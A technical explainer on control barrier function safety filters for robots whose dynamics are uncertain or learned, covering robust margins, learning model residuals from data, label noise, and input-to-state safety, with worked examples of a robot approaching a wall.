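# Control barrier functions under uncertain or learned robot dynamics

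## How a barrier filter corrects commands and where the dynamics model enters

A control barrier function (CBF) is a tool from control theory that keeps a machine inside a set of states its designers regard as safe. Engineers mostly use it as a safety filter on commands from another controller, such as a path planner, a trained neural network or a person holding a joystick. The filter checks each command against a model of how the machine moves. If the model predicts that the command would carry the machine towards the edge of the safe set too fast, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists applications to cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots.

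The whole check depends on the model. Real robots carry unknown loads and drive over unmeasured floors, and designers usually settle for a simplified model because an accurate one is hard to build. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) warns that a controller can lose its guarantees on hardware because of this mismatch. We need the filter's few equations to see how a wrong model affects it and what a designer can do about it.

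### The barrier condition

The theory covers machines whose motion has the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u .$$

Here $x$ is the state (positions, speeds, angles), $\dot x$ is its rate of change, and $u$ is the command. $f(x)$ describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and the input gain $g(x)$ describes how a command alters that change. These dynamics are control-affine, meaning that in a fixed state, doubling the command doubles its contribution to $\dot x$. Many real systems have this form, including those that follow the Lagrangian equations of classical mechanics.

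The designer then picks a function $h(x)$ that is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. The safe set contains all states with $h(x) \ge 0$. The goal is forward invariance, meaning that a robot starting in the safe set never leaves it.

In the 1940s, Nagumo showed that if the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when $\dot h \ge 0$ at every boundary point. This condition gives a controller little help because it constrains the robot only at the boundary. Some later methods required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere, which is too restrictive because the robot could then never move closer to a wall.

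The modern condition sits between the two. A function $h$ is a CBF if in every state some allowed command satisfies

$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is just $\dot h$. (Papers often write its two parts as $L_f h$ and $L_g h\,u$.) The usual choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a constant decay rate $\gamma > 0$. Far from the boundary $h$ may fall quickly. Closer in it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

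The proof that $h$ cannot cross zero takes one line when $\alpha$ is linear. If $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ at all times, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[e^{\gamma t}h\right] = e^{\gamma t}\left(\dot h + \gamma h\right) \ge 0,$$

so $e^{\gamma t}h$ never decreases, and $h(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t}h(0)$. A quantity that starts positive and stays above a decaying exponential stays positive. For general $\alpha$ the theorem goes back to Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Their proof leans on Nagumo's result and therefore needs the non-vanishing gradient, a requirement that the 2019 survey points out and the original paper left unstated.

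In their survey, Ames and colleagues also note that if a safe set is closed and bounded and meets that gradient condition, any control law that keeps the set invariant makes $h$ a CBF on it. The CBF condition therefore excludes no such set that a controller could keep safe. The CBF condition also forces $h$ to rise if the robot leaves the set, where $h$ is negative. They stress this property because noise and modelling errors may well push a real robot out.

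An example small enough to do in one's head will serve from here on. A robot drives along a line towards a wall. Let $h$ be its distance from the wall in metres and $u$ its commanded velocity, positive away from the wall. The model is $\dot h = u$. The truth is

$$\dot h = u + e,$$

where $e$ stands for whatever the model leaves out, such as a sloping floor. The decay rate is 2 per second, and the requested command is always 1 m/s towards the wall, so $u_{\text{req}} = -1$.

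Under the model, the barrier condition is $u \ge -2h$. The filter leaves the request unchanged at 0.5 m or more from the wall. At 0.2 m, it limits the approach speed to 0.4 m/s. If $e$ is zero, the distance shrinks from 0.5 m as $0.5\,e^{-2t}$, so it is about 7 cm after one second and never reaches zero.

### The filter as a quadratic program

At every control step the filter looks for the command nearest to the request that satisfies the condition:

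$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\|u - u_{\text{req}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

The objective is quadratic in $u$, and the constraint is linear in $u$ because the dynamics are control-affine. The problem is therefore a quadratic program, which computers can solve fast enough for a control loop. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses the same program with the same linear decay.

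With one constraint and no limits on the command, the solution needs no solver. Compute the shortfall

$$s = -\big(\nabla h^\top(f + g\,u_{\text{req}}) + \gamma h\big).$$

If the shortfall $s \le 0$, the request already meets the condition and the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter adds the smallest correction that meets the condition, $s\,a/\|a\|^2$, where $a = g^\top\nabla h$. At 0.2 m from the wall the shortfall is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ m/s, so the filter adds 0.6 to the request of $-1$ and sends $-0.4$.

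Actuator limits enter the program as further constraints. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that such programs can then become infeasible, meaning that no command satisfies both the barrier condition and the actuator limits. This can happen even with a perfect model, and it becomes more likely when the filter has to allow for model error.

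### Relative degree

In the wall example the command appears in $\dot h$ directly, because the robot accepts speed commands. Most robots take torques or forces. A torque sets an acceleration, so for a torque-controlled robot at the same wall

$$\dot h = v, \qquad \ddot h = b\,u,$$

where $v$ is the velocity and $b$ depends on the robot's mass and wheels. The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. It is one for the speed-controlled robot and two for the torque-controlled robot.

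At relative degree two, the barrier condition becomes $v \ge -\gamma h$, which does not contain the torque $u$. The plain filter therefore cannot use it to correct a command, because no choice of torque changes whether the condition holds at that instant.

The remedy that Ames and colleagues set out, the exponential CBF, applies the barrier idea twice. Define a second function $h_1 = v + p_1 h$ with $p_1 > 0$. As long as $h_1 \ge 0$, the velocity satisfies $v \ge -p_1 h$, and that is the old condition on $h$ with decay rate $p_1$. So it suffices to keep $h_1$ non-negative. Its derivative does contain the torque, which gives the filter a usable constraint:

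$$b\,u + p_1 v \ge -p_2\,(v + p_1 h), \qquad p_2 > 0.$$

The guarantee applies only if the robot starts with both $h \ge 0$ and $h_1 \ge 0$. For a torque-controlled robot 0.2 m from the wall and closing at 1 m/s, setting $p_1 = 2$ per second gives $h_1 = -0.6$, so the guarantee does not apply even though the robot has not touched the wall. Raising $p_1$ to 5 per second brings $h_1$ up to zero, so the guarantee applies again, but the constraint then requires immediate braking at 5 m/s² or more, which the motors may not be able to deliver.

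Relative degree depends on both $h$ and the dynamics, so the kind of robot alone does not determine it. In one of the survey's two examples, a bipedal robot must land its feet on stepping stones, and the constraints on the position of the swinging foot have relative degree two. In the other, a force-driven vehicle keeps a time gap to the vehicle ahead through $h = D - \tau v_f$, where $D$ is the distance, $\tau$ the minimum gap in seconds and $v_f$ the follower's speed. Because this $h$ includes a speed, the force appears in its first derivative, and the relative degree is one.

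Most papers on learned dynamics assume relative degree one. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function Under Uncertain Dynamics* (2023) justifies this assumption with the construction above, which converts a function of higher relative degree into one of relative degree one. This conversion may be unreliable when the model is imperfect, as the next step shows.

### Where the model error enters

Suppose the filter uses a nominal model $\hat f(x) + \hat g(x)u$ and the true robot obeys

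$$\dot x = \hat f(x) + \hat g(x)u + \varepsilon(x,u).$$

The last term is the model error, which many papers call the residual. It is a vector with as many entries as the state, and in general it depends on the command as well as the state. The true rate of change of $h$ is then

$$\dot h = \underbrace{\nabla h^\top\big(\hat f + \hat g u\big)}_{\text{what the filter computes}} + \underbrace{\nabla h^\top \varepsilon}_{\text{what it misses}} .$$

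The second term is a single number, however many entries $\varepsilon$ has, because the barrier condition depends on $\varepsilon$ only through its component along the gradient of $h$. A robot driving beside a wall can slide any distance parallel to it without changing its clearance, but even a small slip towards the wall reduces that clearance. Castañeda and colleagues therefore learn the scalar term instead of the full dynamics, so the regression has only one output to fit.

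*Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states that when $\dot h$ contains an unknown term, such as $e$ here, nobody can verify whether a given command satisfies the barrier condition. At 0.2 m from the wall, the filter allows an approach at 0.4 m/s, exactly the permitted limit. If the floor slopes and $e = -0.3$ m/s, the robot actually approaches at 0.7 m/s, and the filter does not detect the violation because its calculation omits $e$.

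At higher relative degree, each derivative of $h$ can be split in the same way. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with High Relative Degree for Safety-Critical Control* (2020) shows that the derivative in which the input first appears equals its nominal value plus a remainder $\Delta + \Sigma u$, provided that $h$ has the same relative degree for the nominal model, the true system and the error. The lower derivatives can also have remainders, which can make the conversion to relative degree one incorrect. For the torque-controlled robot, $h_1 = v + p_1 h$ is correct if $v$ is the true velocity. If the robot infers $v$ from its wheels while they slip, it computes the wrong $h_1$ and its filter enforces the wrong set. An error in the robot's mass leaves $h_1$ correct because it first appears in $\ddot h$.

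### A constant margin for the error

The most direct defence is to tighten the condition by the worst that the error could do. Assume a number $r$ with $\|\varepsilon(x,u)\| \le r$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, gives

$$\nabla h^\top\varepsilon \ \ge\ -\|\nabla h\|\,\|\varepsilon\| \ \ge\ -\|\nabla h\|\,r .$$

So if the filter enforces

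$$\nabla h^\top\big(\hat f + \hat g u\big) + \gamma h \ \ge\ \|\nabla h\|\,r,$$

the true robot satisfies $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$, and the exponential argument goes through as before. Long, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control Synthesis with Uncertain Dynamics and Constraints*, trace robust CBFs for worst-case disturbance bounds to Jankovic. The form given here, with its proof, follows Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. The program stays quadratic, since the margin is a constant once the state is known. (When the input gain is uncertain and the bound grows with the command, the program becomes a second-order cone program.)

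The factor $\|\nabla h\|$ converts a bound on the robot's motion into a bound on $\dot h$. For the wall it equals 1, because moving one metre changes $h$ by one metre. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a simulated maze with round obstacles, where $h$ is the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus a squared safety radius. The gradient's length is then twice the distance from the centre, so the filter must subtract $2r$ times that distance.

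For the wall, the robust condition is $u \ge -2h + r$. The table shows how three margins affect the robot that keeps requesting 1 m/s towards the wall.

| Margin $r$ | Fastest approach allowed at 0.2 m | Resting distance, no push | With a steady push of 0.3 m/s towards the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 m/s | 0 m (approached, never crossed) | crosses into the wall |
| 0.1 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 0.05 m | crosses into the wall |
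| 0.3 m/s | 0.1 m/s | 0.15 m | approaches the wall, never crosses |

With a margin of 0.3 m/s and a push of the same size, the two cancel. The true motion is $\dot h = -2h + 0.3 - 0.3 = -2h$, the braking curve the designer wanted. Without the push, the motion is $\dot h = -2h + 0.3$, and the robot stops 0.15 m short of the boundary. The guarantee requires the margin on every run, so the robot gives up these 15 cm even when the floor is level. If the floor slopes the other way and pushes the robot back at 0.3 m/s, the robot stops 0.3 m short. Input-to-state safety addresses how far the robot goes through the boundary when the push exceeds the margin.

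A 15 cm margin can prevent a robot from docking or passing through a doorway. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) argues more generally that keeping a fixed set invariant under disturbances can make a controller conservative and degrade its performance. In *Disturbance Observer-based Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Wang and Xu (2024) estimate the disturbance while the robot runs and compensate for it, so the filter need not assume the worst case. Learning the error also reduces conservatism by making $r$ smaller, but it does not eliminate the margin. *Neural Barriers* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the residual but acknowledges that prediction errors may lead to safety violations, so its filter satisfies the barrier condition for the worst residual within a bound.

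There is some slack in where the bound must hold. The usual assumption is $\|\varepsilon(x,u)\| \le r$ for every state and every command. The proof uses the inequality only at the states the robot visits and the commands it sends there, so a bound along the path taken is enough:

$$\sup_{t\in[0,T]}\|\varepsilon(x(t),u(t))\| \le r .$$

The bound on model error only has to cover the places the robot goes, so a steep ramp at the far end of the warehouse does not matter if the robot never drives there. This makes it much easier to estimate the bound from recorded runs. However, the margin changes the robot's commands and therefore its path, which affects the errors it encounters.

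Real filters run in steps, and the same idea carries over. If the model predicts the next state $\hat f(x,u)$ with an error of at most $r$ per step, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues require

$$h\big(\hat f(x,u)\big) - L_h\, r \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1,$$

where $L_h$ limits how much $h$ can change per unit of movement and takes over the role of $\|\nabla h\|$. For the wall with steps of 0.1 s, a push of 0.3 m/s is an error of 0.03 m per step, and a decay rate of 2 per second becomes 0.2 per step. Substituting these gives $u \ge -2h + 0.3$ again.

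### The assumption that most results share

The designer checks that $h$ is a CBF for the nominal model, but this does not guarantee that a safe command exists on the real robot. Most papers then assume that $h$ is a CBF for the true system too. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* makes this its first assumption and equates it with $h$ having the same relative degree for the model and the true system, which follows if the real robot has the actuation capability that the model assumes. Castañeda and colleagues call the assumption standard and say that a large class of systems can meet it if the designer knows the degree of actuation.

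This assumption is mild if commands are unlimited, as Castañeda and colleagues allow. If $g^\top\nabla h$ is nowhere zero, a large enough command can raise $\dot h to any value, so the condition has a solution in every state. The assumption is much stronger for real motors, which limit the command. Suppose the robot at the wall can drive at no more than 1 m/s and the unmodelled push is 1.5 m/s. At the boundary the best it can achieve is $\dot h = 1 - 1.5 = -0.5$ m/s, so $h$ is not a CBF for this robot, although it is one for the model. Even if the push were learned exactly, the designer would need a smaller safe set or a stronger motor.

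The robust condition partly removes the need for this assumption. If the designer can show that in every state some allowed command meets the condition with margin $r$, and $r$ bounds the error everywhere, then the same command meets the plain condition on the true system, and the assumption follows. The designer must still justify $r$ as a bound on the error.

Even where the assumption holds, it guarantees only that a safe command exists. The filter needs some information about the error to determine which commands are safe, and for most robots that information has to come from data.

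## Learning the model error from the robot's own runs

A robot driving under a safety filter produces data for correcting the filter's model. The robot records its states and commands on each run, and the gap between predicted and actual motion is a sample of the model error. The designer can use this data to fit the full dynamics, the residual of a physical model, or only the scalar error in $\dot h$.

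### What to fit

Fitting the full dynamics requires no physical model. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, train a neural network with two parts, $f_\phi$ and $g_\phi$, so that

$$x_t + \big(f_\phi(x_t) + g_\phi(x_t)u_t\big)\Delta t$$

comes as close as possible to the recorded next state. The filter stays a quadratic program. The price is that the network has to learn everything from data, even that position changes at the rate of velocity. For a simulated car with three state variables, their dataset holds 1,500 runs of 500 steps, or 750,000 transitions.

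Starting from a physical model reduces how much has to be learned. In *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017) keep the standard quadrotor equations and learn only the error in them. They subtract the model's prediction from the measured $\dot x$ and fit the remainder with Gaussian processes (GPs), a regression method that returns a predicted value and a variance at every point. They use six GPs, one for each of three accelerations and three orientation-angle rates. Far from any data, the GPs' predictions return to zero, so the controller falls back on the physical model, which it couldn't do if a network had learned the full dynamics.

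The narrowest target is the error in $\dot h$ itself. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues chose it in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, where they split it into two parts:

$$\nabla h^\top\varepsilon = b(x) + a(x)^\top u .$$

$b$ comes from the error in the drift $\hat f$, and $a$ comes from the error in the input gain $\hat g$. The Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, has four state variables and one motor command, which gives the following counts.

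| Target | Functions to fit for the Segway | Label for each sample | If the designer changes $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dynamics | 8 | next state | the fit still holds |
| Residual of a physical model | 8 at most, fewer if some equations are exact | measured minus predicted motion | the fit still holds |
| Scalar error in $\dot h$ | 2 | measured minus predicted $\dot h$ | refit |

The scalar target reduces the number of outputs, but both $a$ and $b$ still depend on all four state variables, so the data must cover the same range of states as before.

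Learning only the scalar also ties the fit to one $h$. A model of how far the robot slips towards the wall on its left does not predict how far it will slip towards the wall ahead. To switch to a new $h$, the designer must compute it along the logged runs and fit the scalar again, whereas a model of the whole residual $\varepsilon$ would only need to be multiplied by the new gradient. Refitting works if the logs contain full states, though the new $h$ may also send the robot to places where it has never driven, so the logs have no data there.

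A second drawback of learning only the scalar error is that a tracking controller can't use it, because the controller needs the error in every direction of motion. Wang and colleagues feed their GP predictions to the flight controller as well as to the filter, and the quadrotor then follows its path more closely.

### One episode

Take the robot at the wall again, with the unmodelled slope of $e = -0.3$ m/s. On the first run the nominal filter sends $u = -0.4$ at 0.2 m from the wall. A tenth of a second later the range sensor reads 0.13 m, which gives the label

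$$\dot h \approx \frac{0.13 - 0.20}{0.1} = -0.7 \text{ m/s}.$$

The model predicted $-0.4$ m/s, so the residual is $-0.3$ m/s. The designer collects the residuals from the whole run and fits an estimate $\hat e$ to them. In this example, the constant $-0.3$ fits them all.

The updated filter requires $u + \hat e \ge -2h$. At 0.2 m it sends $-0.1$ instead of $-0.4$, and the robot approaches at 0.4 m/s, the speed the designer intended. The robot then runs again with this filter, and the next fit uses both the old and new samples.

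On this floor the learned filter sends the same commands as the filter with a fixed margin of 0.3 m/s. On a level floor it would learn $\hat e = 0$ and would not give up the 15 cm that the fixed margin does. But the estimate covers only the push present in the data. The first run also uses the uncorrected filter, which lets this robot cross into the wall. The designer therefore has to do that run where a breach does no harm, or set the boundary of the safe set well short of the real wall.

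Taylor and colleagues repeat this loop over many episodes, with two precautions. Ordinary regression assumes that samples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. Samples from a run violate this, since each state follows from the one before, and every update of the filter changes where the robot goes. So after each episode they refit on the data from all episodes so far, an idea they take from an imitation-learning algorithm called DAgger. They also introduce the learned filter gradually. The command in episode $j$ is

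$$u_j = (1-w_j)\,u_{\text{nominal}} + w_j\,u_{\text{learned}},$$

with weights $w_j$ between 0 and 1 that they choose by judgement and never decrease. This limits how abruptly the robot's behaviour can change, but it does not make the intermediate episodes safe. At 0.2 m from the wall a weight of one half gives $u = -0.25$, and the robot closes at 0.55 m/s when the limit is 0.4.

In their 2019 simulation, Taylor and colleagues changed the Segway's mass and electrical parameters by up to 15% but left the filter's model unchanged. The function $h$ limited the pitch angle and the pitch rate. With the nominal filter, $h$ dropped below zero twice. They then ran ten episodes from different starting points, fitted $a$ and $b$ with small neural networks, and raised the weights linearly. With the resulting filter, $h$ stayed positive.

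The test on a physical Segway was simpler. It limited only the pitch rate while the robot followed a set speed profile. The team recorded three runs under the nominal filter, fitted the networks, and deployed the learned filter at full weight. Again $h$ went below zero without learning and stayed above it with learning. That is encouraging for three runs of data, but the hardware test had only one round of data collection and training, and the paper gives no failure rate over repeated trials. A follow-up, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020), ran further episodes on the Segway in simulation and on hardware, and measured how much learning reduces the disturbance term in a bound on the worst safety violation.

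In *ProBF*, Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how often the neural-network version fails on a simulated Segway. They trained it for five episodes, tested it from ten new random starting points, and repeated the procedure ten times. The robot left the safe set in 47% of the test trials on average, with a standard deviation of about 31 points between repetitions. Most of the breaches were small. A GP fitted to the same scalar error, with a margin based on its variance, cut the rate to 24%. The scalar fit can therefore work well from one starting point and fail from another, so a single successful run is little evidence that it will succeed elsewhere.

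### Noise in the labels

No sensor measures $\dot h$ in the Segway experiments, so the label comes from numerical differentiation, which amplifies noise. If the range sensor at the wall has a standard error of 5 mm, the difference between two readings has a standard error of about 7 mm. Over 0.1 s, this adds 0.07 m/s of noise to the label. Over 0.01 s, it adds 0.7 m/s, more than twice the push the designer is trying to learn.

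Longer intervals reduce the noise but introduce a bias, because the filter keeps changing the command while the robot slows down. Under a continuously updated nominal filter, the robot approaches the wall at 0.7 m/s when it is 0.2 m away, but its average speed over the next 0.3 s is 0.53 m/s. A designer who treats that average as the speed at the starting point gets a residual of $-0.13$ m/s instead of $-0.3$ m/s. The filter would then correct for less than half of the slope's effect.

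Averaging over many samples helps if the model error is nearly the same at all of them. Averaging a hundred independent samples cuts the noise tenfold. If the model error changes quickly from place to place, a fit smooth enough to remove the noise also smooths away those changes.

The same problem arises when the model predicts the next state instead of a rate. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) labels each sample with the recorded next state minus the predicted one, which avoids dividing by a small time step. But a smaller time step also shrinks the error to be learned. In 0.01 s, the slope moves the robot by 3 mm, while the noise is still 7 mm.

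Higher relative degree amplifies the sensor noise further, because each additional derivative divides by the time step again. With readings 0.1 s apart, the 5 mm sensor gives a second derivative with a standard error of 1.2 m/s². In a planar quadrotor simulation, Kumar and colleagues needed fourth derivatives of $h$ and report "spiky residuals". Training diverged in one of ten repetitions for both the neural network and the GP.

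### Data from one way of driving

Even noise-free labels may not determine the model error. If the request is always the same, the robot receives the same command each time it returns to a given place, so the data cannot show how much of the error comes from the drift and how much from the input gain.

At 0.2 m from the wall, every sample from the first run has $u = -0.4$ and $\dot h = -0.7$. Suppose the designer fits $\dot h = u + au + b$. The true values $a = 0$, $b = -0.3$ match the data, but so do $a = 0.75$, $b = 0$, which would mean a level floor and wheels that respond 75% more strongly than the model assumes. With those values the filter allows $u = -0.4/1.75 \approx -0.23$, and the robot closes at 0.53 m/s, still over the limit of 0.4 m/s. The next episode supplies a second command at the same distance, which is enough to determine both $a$ and $b$. More samples at $u = -0.4$ would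 not be.

The training data's coverage of states matters just as much. Kumar and colleagues sampled the starting states for their training runs from a fixed region. When the simulated Segway started from the centre of that region, both the neural network and the GP kept it safe. When it started nearer the edge, the network and the GP's mean prediction both let it go slightly outside the safe set. When the simulated quadrotor started from one corner of the region, the filter with the neural network sent it straight into the forbidden area.

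Wang and colleagues send the robot to collect the data its model lacks. They begin with a small safe set that the filter can certify despite a poor model. The robot flies to the state in this set where the GP's variance is largest, while the filter corrects its commands, and takes a measurement there. The algorithm then refits the GP and enlarges the safe set as far as the new fit permits. These steps repeat until the set stops growing. The method assumes that some controller can steer the robot to any state the algorithm selects. *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* (2023) also collects data on purpose, but does so to restore an allowed command when the filter has none.

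The quadrotor in the 2017 work was simulated. It weighed 1.4 times what the model assumed and flew in a constant wind equivalent to 0.1 g. Its vertical speed entered $h$ through a term $\mu\dot z^2$, so a smaller $\mu$ permits faster vertical flight. Learning reduced $\mu$ from 6.3 to 0.6, which more than triples the vertical speed allowed at the centre of the region, and the quadrotor stayed in the certified set throughout learning. The GPs predicted much better in unexplored places when position was not an input. Because the wind was the same everywhere, position added no information and only made new places look unlike the training data.

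The method assumes that the error depends only on the state, but this test violates that assumption. A wrong mass changes how strongly a given thrust accelerates the vehicle, so the true error also depends on the thrust, which is not an input to the GPs. The good result suggests that the method can still work when its assumption is partly violated, at least in this simulation.

### Learning while the policy changes

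Reinforcement learning makes the loop harder because the controller that generates the commands also changes after every episode. Cheng and colleagues put a filter with a GP residual between such a controller and the robot. In each episode, the controller outputs commands, the filter corrects them, and the recorded transitions are used to update both the controller and the GP.

They tested this in 2019 on two simulated tasks. In one, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, although the mass and length in its model were 40% too high. In the other, the algorithm drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 m from its neighbours, with a crude model of its own car and an inaccurate one of the drivers around it. With the filter, the system never left the safe set during training in either task. Without it, the same learning algorithms swung the pendulum far outside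 its limits, and almost all car trials ended in collisions. By the end of training on the pendulum, the filter no longer had to intervene because the learned controller already stayed within the limits.

The pendulum has the same mismatch as the quadrotor, and here it is large. A torque's effect on the pendulum is proportional to $1/(ml^2)$, so errors of 40% in both mass and length make the model underestimate that effect by a factor of 2.7. The residual model has no term for the command. The paper's probability statement assumes that the error does not depend on the command, so it does not fully explain why the pendulum stayed safe in the experiments.

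Long training also produces more data than a GP can practically use, because an exact fit to $N$ points takes time proportional to $N^3$. The designer must therefore decide which points to discard. Cheng and colleagues keep only the latest batch of about 1,000 points, which matches the data to the current controller but loses data collected in other states under earlier controllers. Wang and colleagues keep 300 points and discard whichever is least similar to the current state, which kept each GP prediction under 20 ms.

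Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, try to keep both local detail and older information. Their GP always holds 100 points, 50 for the neighbourhood of the current state and 50 for everywhere else. When a new measurement joins the local group, the local point with the least weight in the current prediction moves to the other group. The algorithm then deletes the point in that second group that is most similar to the rest of the data, because its neighbours already provide most of its information. The algorithm does not directly consider a point's age, so an old measurement from a rarely visited place can remain indefinitely. The update reuses the previous matrix inverse, so its computation time grows with the square of the number of points instead of the cube.

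Their two tests are again simulations, with a new sample every millisecond. One uses a pendulum with unknown friction and drag. In the other, a wheeled robot drives among four obstacles on ground with an unknown 30° slope. Gutierrez and Hoagg compare three versions of each:

- When the filter and the tracking controller both use the updated GP, the robot stays safe and reaches its targets.
- When only the filter uses it, the robot stays safe but follows its target poorly.
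- When only the tracking controller uses it and the filter keeps its initial, very wide error bound, the robot stays safe, but the filter intervenes constantly and performance suffers.

All three versions were safe because the initial bound already covered the true error, so learning improved performance but not safety. In the Segway case, by contrast, the filter began with no margin and needed the learned correction to stay safe.

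### A learned model in the filter or in the barrier

So far the designer has written $h$ by hand. Tayal and colleagues learn the barrier from recorded data as well, which raises the question of where a learned dynamics model causes the most harm. They test on the simulated car described above, which moves at constant speed, steers within limits, and must avoid one round obstacle.

Their barrier $B$ follows a recursion. If $\ell(x)$ is the distance to the obstacle, then ideally

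$$B(x_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u} B(x_{t+1})\Big\},$$

so a state is safe if it is clear of the obstacle now and some command leads to another safe state. There are two ways to obtain $x_{t+1}$. Tayal and colleagues take it from the recordings and replace the maximum by a fit that gives extra weight to the best recorded outcomes. The dynamics network enters only afterwards, when the filter needs $\dot B$ to check a command. The alternative is to let the network predict $x_{t+1}$ during the training of $B$ too. The table gives their results over 500 episodes.

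| Training of the barrier | Dynamics in the filter | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| from recordings | true | 99.52% |
| from recordings | learned | 98.28% |
| from recordings | learned, half the training steps | 97.03% |
| from recordings | learned, a quarter of the training steps | 96.32% |
| through the learned model | learned | 94.64% |

Tayal and colleagues conclude that the filter tolerates a moderately wrong model, but that designers should avoid training the barrier through the model. They explain that the recursion searches over commands, including some that the recordings do not contain. The network has to extrapolate for those commands, and its mistakes become training targets for $B$. A model error in the filter affects the check made at that moment, while an error learned by $B$ changes the safe set.

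The ranking is clear, but the size of the difference and its explanation are less certain. Failures rise from 0.48% to 1.72% of episodes when the learned model replaces the true one in the filter. The difference is small in percentage points, about twice the spread reported for each figure, but it means more than three times as many failures. Failures also rise with the two undertrained models, roughly doubling when the average prediction error triples. The car's dataset contains steering commands drawn uniformly from the whole permitted range, so the network rarely had to judge an unfamiliar kind of command. Small prediction errors that accumulate through the recursion could produce the same drop in performance, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

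## Input-to-state safety and how far an unmodelled error can push the robot

A learned correction shrinks the model error but rarely removes it, and a margin that was large enough last month may be too small now if the floor has changed. When the error exceeds the margin, the robot can leave the safe set. How far it goes depends largely on how much the error exceeds the margin, because the barrier condition still steers the robot back from outside the set.

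### The depth of a violation

Take the robot at the wall with a decay rate of 2 per second, a margin of 0.1 m/s and a push of 0.3 m/s towards the wall. To leave room for a violation, let the limit now be a line on the floor some way in front of the wall, and let $h$ be the distance to that line. The request keeps pressing forward, so the filter sends the fastest approach it allows, $u = -2h + 0.1$. The true motion is

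$$\dot h = -2h + 0.1 - 0.3 = -2h - 0.2 .$$

If the robot starts 0.5 m from the line, its distance follows $h(t) = 0.6\,e^{-2t} - 0.1$. It crosses the line after about 0.9 s and settles 0.10 m past it. There, the filter commands 0.3 m/s away from the wall, which cancels the push.

The general argument reuses the proof for the plain filter. Let $c$ be the most by which the error can exceed the margin, so that $\dot h \ge -\gamma h - c$. Define $H = h + c/\gamma$. Then

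$$\dot H = \dot h \ \ge\ -\gamma\left(H - \frac{c}{\gamma}\right) - c = -\gamma H .$$

This inequality has the same form as the one that kept $h$ positive when the model was exact, so it keeps $H$ positive. A robot that starts inside the safe set therefore never goes more than $c/\gamma$ past the limit.

Doubling the decay rate halves the depth, but the robot then brakes later and harder. The table varies only the decay rate, with the push, margin and request held fixed.

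| Decay rate | Depth past the line | Distance at which the filter first acts | Deceleration it then commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.20 m | 1.10 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| 2 per second | 0.10 m | 0.55 m | 2.6 m/s² |
| 5 per second | 0.04 m | 0.22 m | 6.5 m/s² |
| 10 per second | 0.02 m | 0.11 m | 13 m/s² |

Few wheeled robots can brake at 13 m/s². If the motors lag behind the command, the lag is itself an unmodelled error, and $c$ grows as the designer raises $\gamma$.

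### The definition and the usual controller

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, made this kind of bounded violation into a formal property, input-to-state safety (ISSf). Romdlony and Jayawardhana had introduced the term in 2016 for systems that must avoid a given set of unsafe states. Kolathaya and Ames restated it for safe sets defined by a function $h$. Their disturbance $d$ adds to the command:

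$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\big(u + d(t)\big).$$

Write $\|d\|_\infty$ for the largest size that $d$ reaches during the run. The safe set is input-to-state safe if there are a strictly increasing function $\rho$ with $\rho(0)=0$ and a limit $\bar d$ such that, for every disturbance with $\|d\|_\infty \le \bar d$, the larger set

$$\{x : h(x) + \rho(\|d\|_\infty) \ge 0\}$$

is forward invariant. In other words, $h$ never falls below $-\rho(\|d\|_\infty)$, and without a disturbance the larger set shrinks back to the original one. For the wall robot with no margin, $\rho$ is the push divided by the decay rate. The limit $\bar d$ is there because $h$ may stop being a useful guide far outside the safe set. Kolathaya and Ames find a version for arbitrarily large disturbances less interesting, since it would allow states far into the unsafe zone.

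A plain barrier controller doesn't always have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

$$\dot x = -x + x^2 u, \qquad h = 2 - x .$$

The command $u = 0$ satisfies the barrier condition because $x$ then decays towards zero. But a constant disturbance of 1 adds $x^2$ to $\dot x$, and from $x = 2$ the state reaches infinity in about 0.7 units of time. The disturbance's effect grows with $x$ because it enters $\dot h$ multiplied by $L_g h = -x^2$.

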